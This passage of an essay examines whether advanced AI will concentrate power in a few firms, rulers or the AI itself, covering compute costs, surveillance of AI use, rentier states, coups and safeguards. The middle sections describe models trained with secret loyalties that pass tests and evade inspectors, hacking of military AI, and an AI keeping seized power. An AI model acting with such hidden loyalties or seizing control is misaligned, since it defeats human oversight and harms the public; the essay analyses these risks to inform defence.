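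He worries that the few organisations that can afford the largest systems will keep all the value those systems create. Others may hand control to the AI itself to gain an economic or military advantage. He therefore thinks concentration of power, in a few organisations or in the AI, could be the "default path".

Recent spending supports his description of the technology. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Even a large state can be far behind. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. The cost of having the best model can rise while the cost of matching last year's best model falls, so Barak's argument is compatible with Roodman and Bye's figures.

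Computing power also limits how many agents each side can run. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that up to nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. If agents were distributed in proportion to population, a country of 50 million people would have about 12.5 million. If its ruler reserved half, citizens would have one agent for every eight people, while the ruler would have more than six million, enough to assign one to watch each group of eight people.

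Barak does not think concentration is inevitable. He accepts that more computing power brings more intelligence, but says people and their legislators can still choose how to use it, and can give up some efficiency to keep their autonomy. He wants developers to make and release AI in ways that distribute power. The essay does not explain how they could do this with machines that only a few organisations can afford.

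### Who uses AI now

Surveys suggest that AI use in the United States is widespread but often light. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in August 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that 25% of business establishments used AI, including more than 60% of those in computing and publishing.

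Large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) charts the bureau's figures to October by firm size. About 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23% of those with one to four. This gap partly reflects the survey question, which asks whether a firm used AI in any business function, so a company with 10,000 employees can answer yes because of a single department. Firms with one to four employees were slightly more likely to use AI than those with five to nine, as one would expect if it sometimes replaces staff.

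For now, the figures support Brynjolfsson and Hitzig slightly more than Goldfarb, but they measure the number of users, not what people achieve. They also come from a country where almost anyone can open an account with an AI company, and a ruler who feared private AI would try to prevent that.

### Seeing and limiting private use

Most people use AI through a company's servers, so the company can record what they ask, refuse some requests and close accounts. A state that controls the company can do the same. It could let bakers use AI to plan deliveries but block anyone who asks for help organising a strike, and it would learn who had asked. Citizens' use of AI could then add more to the ruler's information than to the disturbances the ruler has to deal with.

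When people run an AI model on their own computers, nobody else receives a record of its use, and the developer cannot take the model back. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind the best AI. The police could still search homes, and people who know the state is watching may not dare to use these models. A ruler could also restrict the sale of powerful chips, but people evade even targeted restrictions. Stewart reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, despite American export controls.

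If a ruler blocked AI altogether, a baker could no longer use it to find a new miller, and the ministry would have to handle every shortage itself. Partial limits would cause fewer of these problems but are harder to enforce, because people can use the same model to plan bread deliveries and the movements of demonstrators.

### When private AI strengthens the case for the centre

Widely available AI also helps people who want to do harm. Semafor notes that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, and Goldfarb warns that powerful AI could make cyberattacks, misinformation campaigns and advanced weapons easier. He adds that personalised content could split people into groups that no longer share the same information.

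In October 2026, Epoch AI reported an experiment in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates. It did this for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The attacker learned from each fix where the weakness was, so the defenders' response created a new disturbance.

The strongest argument for central control is the risk of rare but extreme harms. Suppose one adult in ten million would use AI to try to start an epidemic, and each has a 1% chance of succeeding in any year. A country with 50 million adults would have five such people, and the chance of at least one epidemic within ten years would be about 40%. If it is essential that this never happens, letting people sort things out locally is not good enough. The centre could restrict dangerous materials without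 running the economy, but the need to find five people among 50 million might tempt it to read everyone's conversations with AI.

Barak, who works on AI safety, agrees that the risks are real but warns that governments have long used threats to justify taking away freedom. There were Soviet spies in America during the McCarthy era, and the National Security Agency faced real terrorists when Edward Snowden worked there, but he thinks that in hindsight the loss of liberty was not worth it. He wants people to invest in safeguards and to judge both the dangers and the remedies by evidence.

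His examples are less reassuring for threats that a country might not survive. They fit software better, because a browser's developers can use the same cheap AI to search for weaknesses and can deliver fixes sooner after publishing them. A vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute, so the case for central control is stronger for engineered diseases than for cyberattacks.

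## What this means for the concentration of power

Most of the arguments against central control are about how well a central authority governs. Hayek's planners sent flour to the wrong places, and Scott's foresters ended up with less timber, but a ministry can make such mistakes for decades and still be in charge. Assessing the risk that AI will concentrate power therefore also requires knowing how much a ruler has to get right just to stay in power.

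### Governing well and holding power

Ashby's inequality gives a rough estimate of how much less variety a ruler needs to stay in office than to meet his people's needs as well. Imagine a country with twenty conditions that matter to its people, such as whether there is enough bread and whether the water is clean, and one that matters to its ruler, whether he is still in office. Each condition is either good or bad, so the country has about two million possible states, or 21 bits of variety. Assume that each disturbance would produce a different state if the ruler did nothing, and that there are no buffers. A government that wants all twenty-one conditions to be good accepts only one state, so its responses need at least 21 bits of variety. A ruler who cares only about staying in office accepts any of the million or so states in which he does. Those states have 20 bits of variety, so his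 responses need at least 1 bit.

A real ruler needs more than that minimum, and he needs the right responses, such as a loyal regiment near the palace. Unlike a frost, his rivals study his defences before they move. Some of the other conditions matter to him indirectly, because hungry people may riot, but he can feed the capital and let a distant province starve.

Five million Ukrainians died of famine in the early 1930s. In his Project Syndicate column, Acemoglu argues that Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible, for political reasons and possibly to devastate the region, so the famine was not caused by a failure to compute the right allocation of grain. Historians disagree about how far Stalin intended the deaths, and some put more weight on inflated harvest estimates. But accurate figures would have saved lives only if he had wanted to use them for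 that, and they could also have helped him find hidden grain.

Totalitarian rulers have usually tried to do much more than stay in power. The economist Bryan Caplan writes in *The totalitarian threat* (2008) that such governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but needed only a small fraction of their brutality to keep power. He argues that they used most of it to turn ordinary people into willing servants. Remaking everyone's character is at least as ambitious as running an economy, so a ruler who wanted only obedience would have an easier task and might stay in power longer.

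A ruler's survival can depend only loosely on how people live. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, quotes the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on two oil states, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, both earned a little over $8,000 a person each year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and in each a single autocrat stayed in power throughout that time. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor.

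Eibl and Hertog think rulers like Oman's built welfare states because they faced credible threats of revolt. If so, Omanis got clinics partly because they could endanger the sultan. Mises went further and thought a dictator had to follow public opinion or fall. Caplan (2007) argues in *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem* that Mises seriously overestimated how far the threat of revolution disciplines dictators, and the case of Equatorial Guinea supports this. Even so, every ruler so far has needed many people to work, pay taxes, fight and carry out orders, and those people could sometimes demand something in return.

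### Money without taxpayers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they depend on those citizens. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. AI could remove these reasons without anyone planning to seize power.

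Drago and Laine describe how AI could concentrate power by changing where governments get their money. Governments now recover some of the cost of educating citizens by taxing their earnings. If AI did most jobs more cheaply than people, companies would stop hiring people, and governments would tax AI companies instead. Spending on schools would then bring in little revenue, so governments would have a reason to cut it. People who earn nothing cannot strike or fund a campaign, so they would find it harder to reverse the cuts.

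Corporate taxes brought in 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether other countries' figures start to look like these.

Norway is also the best counterexample. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person, yet the country remains one of the world's most democratic. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Some of the countries leading in AI are established democracies, so Norway may be a better guide to their future than Equatorial Guinea. Retired people also pay little tax on earnings, but democracies still look after them because they vote. So the argument about money is strongest where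 votes already count for little, and elsewhere it holds only if something else weakens elections first.

Oil states have still needed soldiers, police and clerks even when they did not need taxpayers, but an AI-rich state might need few people in any of these roles.

### Force without soldiers who can refuse

Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government can't treat the people its soldiers come from too badly, because the soldiers may overthrow it, stand aside or refuse an order. People plotting a coup also depend on soldiers' cooperation. If a coup needs 1,000 soldiers, and each has a 1% chance of refusing or reporting it, the chance that all of them go along is about one in 23,000. If it needs only ten people, the chance is about 90%. This calculation assumes that soldiers decide independently, which they don't. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, notes in its profile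 *Extreme power concentration* that a few battalions have sometimes taken a country by persuading the rest not to intervene. But those plotters still had to persuade people, and an army of machines would remove much of that need.

The profile describes three ways a small group could get control of such an army. The simplest is a flawed chain of command. An army buys AI systems trained to obey the head of state rather than the law, and replaces many of its soldiers with them. If the head of state then orders the systems to surround parliament, nobody in the chain can refuse.

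Secret loyalties would take longer to arrange. Somebody at an AI company would train a model to serve one person's interests while behaving normally in tests. That model would help build later models and pass the loyalty on to them. Ministries and armies would buy these later models, and their inspectors would find nothing because they have weaker AI than the company. The systems could then act together whenever the person they serve chooses.

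The last route is hacking. A company or country with a long lead in cyberattacks could take over many military systems at once, or switch them off while a small force seizes the capital.

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies the main risks as AI that is loyal to one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and a small group's exclusive access to the most powerful systems. One reader of a post about the paper pointed out that the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and could not easily use people to check it, because most people would oppose the coup. An AI with its own goals might then keep the power.

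Running an army's systems on copies of one model could also make a coup harder. If the model reliably refuses illegal orders, a plotter cannot pick out the few units willing to obey. But because all the systems would follow or refuse an order together, the risk of a coup depends heavily on who trains the model and who can retrain it.

### Influence without a coup

A small group might also gain control while every institution stayed in place. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how economic centralisation could lead to political centralisation. If AI makes large organisations more efficient, a few firms could earn more, giving them more to spend on lobbying and more say over which questions politicians discuss. They cite evidence from before the current AI boom that American policy follows the views of economic elites and organised interests more closely than those of average citizens.

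The same firms may also control what people learn about politics, because their systems search, summarise and select the news. In the longer run, AI might make studying seem less worthwhile. Education is associated with political participation and stable democracy, so less of it could weaken citizens' ability to resist. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat this last effect as an open question, and say that the danger of centralisation depends less on centralisation itself than on whether someone can hold the powerful to account.

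80,000 Hours illustrates how control over information might work with a fictional story about Apex AI, a company that supplies the advisers and economic models for a council overseeing American AI. When the president proposes blocking one of Apex's mergers, the models predict economic collapse and a Chinese victory, and the proposal fails. Voters who ask their own AI assistants about the merger hear that it serves the national interest. Apex doesn't need to seize the council because it already shapes what the other members know.

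Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that once other industries depend on a few companies' AI, those companies could put pressure on a firm or a whole country by cutting it off, much as workers do in a general strike. Workers have used that power for over a century, and it would pass to whoever owned the machines that replaced them.

Growth could eventually make one country or company richer than everyone else combined. If a country starts with a quarter of the world economy and grows at 30% a year while the rest grows at 3%, it will have 99% after about 24 years. At 10% a year, it would take about 87 years. Competitors would probably copy, steal or buy the technology long before then, as they do now, and 80,000 Hours itself calls this route speculative.

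Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the economy, the state and culture will reliably correct one another. For example, people who lose their jobs and live on a government income depend less on companies but much more on the government, and by then the companies are rich enough to influence it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted AI progress. A long pause would give people time to change laws and institutions, though it would not restore bargaining power they had already lost.

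### Must an over-centralised regime fail?

Some people take comfort in the idea that a regime this centralised would collapse. They expect that nobody would dare tell its leaders the truth, and that it would stagnate without rival firms and independent inventors. They also expect that after its founder died, his successors would fight for control or relax the system, and that a better-run country would eventually overtake or defeat it.

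History offers some support. In highlights from his chapter, posted on Econlib in 2005, Caplan notes that Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years before losing a war, that Soviet killing fell sharply after Stalin died, and that China began moving towards a market economy after Mao's death. He asks whether these regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident, because future rulers could learn from accidents.

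The record looks less comforting where regimes gave up remaking society but kept their monopoly on power. The Soviet Communist Party ruled for 74 years, through famine, world war and a long economic decline. The Chinese party has governed since 1949. North Korea's ruling family has held power since 1948, has passed it from father to son twice, and survived a famine in the 1990s that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. Poor information and stagnation left all three countries poorer than they could have been but did not quickly bring down their rulers.

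*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which reviews research on authoritarian rule, attributes the long lives of such regimes to a mixture of subtle manipulation and targeted repression meant to stop opposition early. Both take fewer resources than mass terror, and the regime has to watch and influence only a fairly small number of people, such as officers, rich businessmen and possible opposition leaders.

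AI would weaken some of the pressures on a badly run regime more than others. It could reveal what frightened officials conceal, though repression would still distort some of the data. It could also make stagnation less of a threat to the regime. A government that cannot discover which new products people want could still use machines to grow food, repair power stations and build drones. Its people would be poorer than those in neighbouring countries, but the state could still pay for its defences.

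AI's effect on succession is harder to predict. 80,000 Hours warns that a government run by AI could preserve a dead dictator's values indefinitely. If a regime changes leader every twenty years, and each change has a one-in-three chance of ending or greatly softening it, its chance of lasting through five changes, or about a century, is roughly 13%. If AI cut the risk at each change to one in twenty, that chance would rise to 77%. But AI would not settle who gives it orders after the founder's death. His heirs would have even more reason to fight over the system, since the winner would control the army, the police and the files. If he had left the AI in charge with fixed goals, it might avoid that fight but respond badly to circumstances he hadn't foreseen.

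Popular revolt would lose much of its force if AI replaced workers and soldiers. A strike hurts a ruler who needs workers, and a crowd frightens one whose soldiers might join it. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues instead that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because autonomous software crosses borders, secret police cannot intimidate it, and automation will leave many citizens redundant and angry. The first two points are serious for a ruler who cannot control his own AI or keep out foreign systems. The third would give people a reason to rebel, but rebellion has worked mainly because regimes needed the people rebelling, and an automated state would no longer need them.

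AI does least to relieve the pressure from rival countries, and may increase it. If several countries have advanced AI, a country that wastes it will fall behind. Caplan thinks outside competition also makes succession more dangerous, because a totalitarian state has to expose its future leaders to foreign ideas to keep up, and some of them lose faith in the system.

That pressure exists only while there are other countries. According to a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, a totalitarian world government would have no foreign army to fear and no freer country for its subjects to envy. In a later post on Econlib (2008), written long before today's AI, Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of such a government emerging within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. A large empire can also break up from within, because governors and generals have territory and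 troops of their own. Of the remaining pressures, AI could weaken this one most, since a general who commands machines has no followers if the centre can switch them off.

Even if an over-centralised regime eventually falls, it can do enormous damage first. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for only four years and murdered about a quarter of the population, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*.

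### Ways to keep power spread out

The law of requisite variety is weak protection against concentrated power, because an authority can fail to regulate society and still remain in power. People who want power to stay spread out have to block the specific steps by which a few people could take or keep it.

Rival centres of power make it harder both to seize power and to keep it. Competition between AI companies makes it harder for one to gain the long lead that secret loyalties and hacking depend on, which is one reason Carvalho considers competition policy a critical tool. Independent countries with their own AI can shelter exiles, resist an aggressor and show people another way of living. 80,000 Hours suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States. But rivals also race each other, and a government that fears losing may hand control of its army to AI too soon.

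Legal limits apply when somebody gives an order. A country could require its military AI to obey the law rather than any one person, have several bodies inspect it for hidden loyalties, and make certain orders invalid unless separate offices approve them. If three offices must approve an order and a plotter has an independent 10% chance of capturing each, the chance of capturing all three is 0.1%, but it may be close to 10% if all three take advice from the same AI. Someone must also enforce these laws if a ruler ignores them, and if the enforcer is an AI, the protection lasts only as long as the ruler cannot retrain it.

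Wide access to AI would mainly help against secrecy and persuasion. Journalists, legislators and auditors with good models could check a government's claims and notice when official advice always favours the same company. For the most dangerous abilities, 80,000 Hours proposes sharing access among several trusted bodies, such as the US Congress and independent auditors, instead of the whole public. Access alone would not make strikes effective again or give citizens an army. Owning a share of the profits would help citizens more financially, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention social wealth funds and universal dividends as possibilities, without endorsing them. A ruler could still cancel a dividend, so this protection depends on the others.

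Stronger government supervision of AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power but could make it easier for an official to do so. Public warnings about how a small group might take control could also inspire ambitious people to try it.

Norway had honest courts, an active press and a capable civil service before it found oil, and countries that tried to build them afterwards have mostly struggled. Such institutions will probably also be easier to build before governments come to rely on AI than afterwards. Soldiers who can refuse orders and taxpayers whose money the government needs can help secure them, and AI may soon leave a country with fewer of both.

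### The case for some central capacity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known argument for a stronger centre in his 2019 paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis, which *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* summarises. He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white or nearly so, but one might be black, meaning that by default it destroys the civilisation that invents it. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's people or halving world output for more than a decade. If a few people anywhere could cause that, the case for central control would extend well beyond engineered diseases.

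Concentration could reduce other dangers as well. A single developer would face no competitive pressure to neglect safety, a single world power would have no rival to fight, and nobody else would have the means to make a plague. 80,000 Hours accepts this but argues that regulation, treaties and better safety research could reduce the same risks. It also warns that the struggle to become the sole power might be the most dangerous period.

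Caplan is more suspicious. He thinks exaggerated fears of doom could become the excuse for a world government, and that "unification itself is the greater threat". But guarding against a catastrophe does not always require a world government. As one reader of his post pointed out, the people worried about asteroids wanted only a few tens of millions of dollars for telescopes and computers.

Comparing the risk of catastrophe with the risk of permanent tyranny requires numbers nobody has. If a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, a central body that halves that chance would cut the risk over a century from about 9.5% to 4.9%. But if there is also a 0.1% chance each year that somebody captures the body and rules through it permanently, the chance of that happening within the century is about 9.5%. The body would then do more harm than good, unless the catastrophe was much worse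 than permanent tyranny. If the capture risk were a tenth as large, the body would be well worth having.

Ashby's terms suggest how to reduce the risk of capture. Preventing one kind of disaster is a narrow goal, like staying in power, so an agency can pursue it with few kinds of response. An agency against engineered diseases might inspect laboratories, control a few materials and halt suspicious orders for DNA, but have no police, army or right to read private messages. It would sometimes miss a threat that a more powerful agency would catch. But whoever captured it would get only a register of laboratories and the power to stop deliveries, too little to rule a country.
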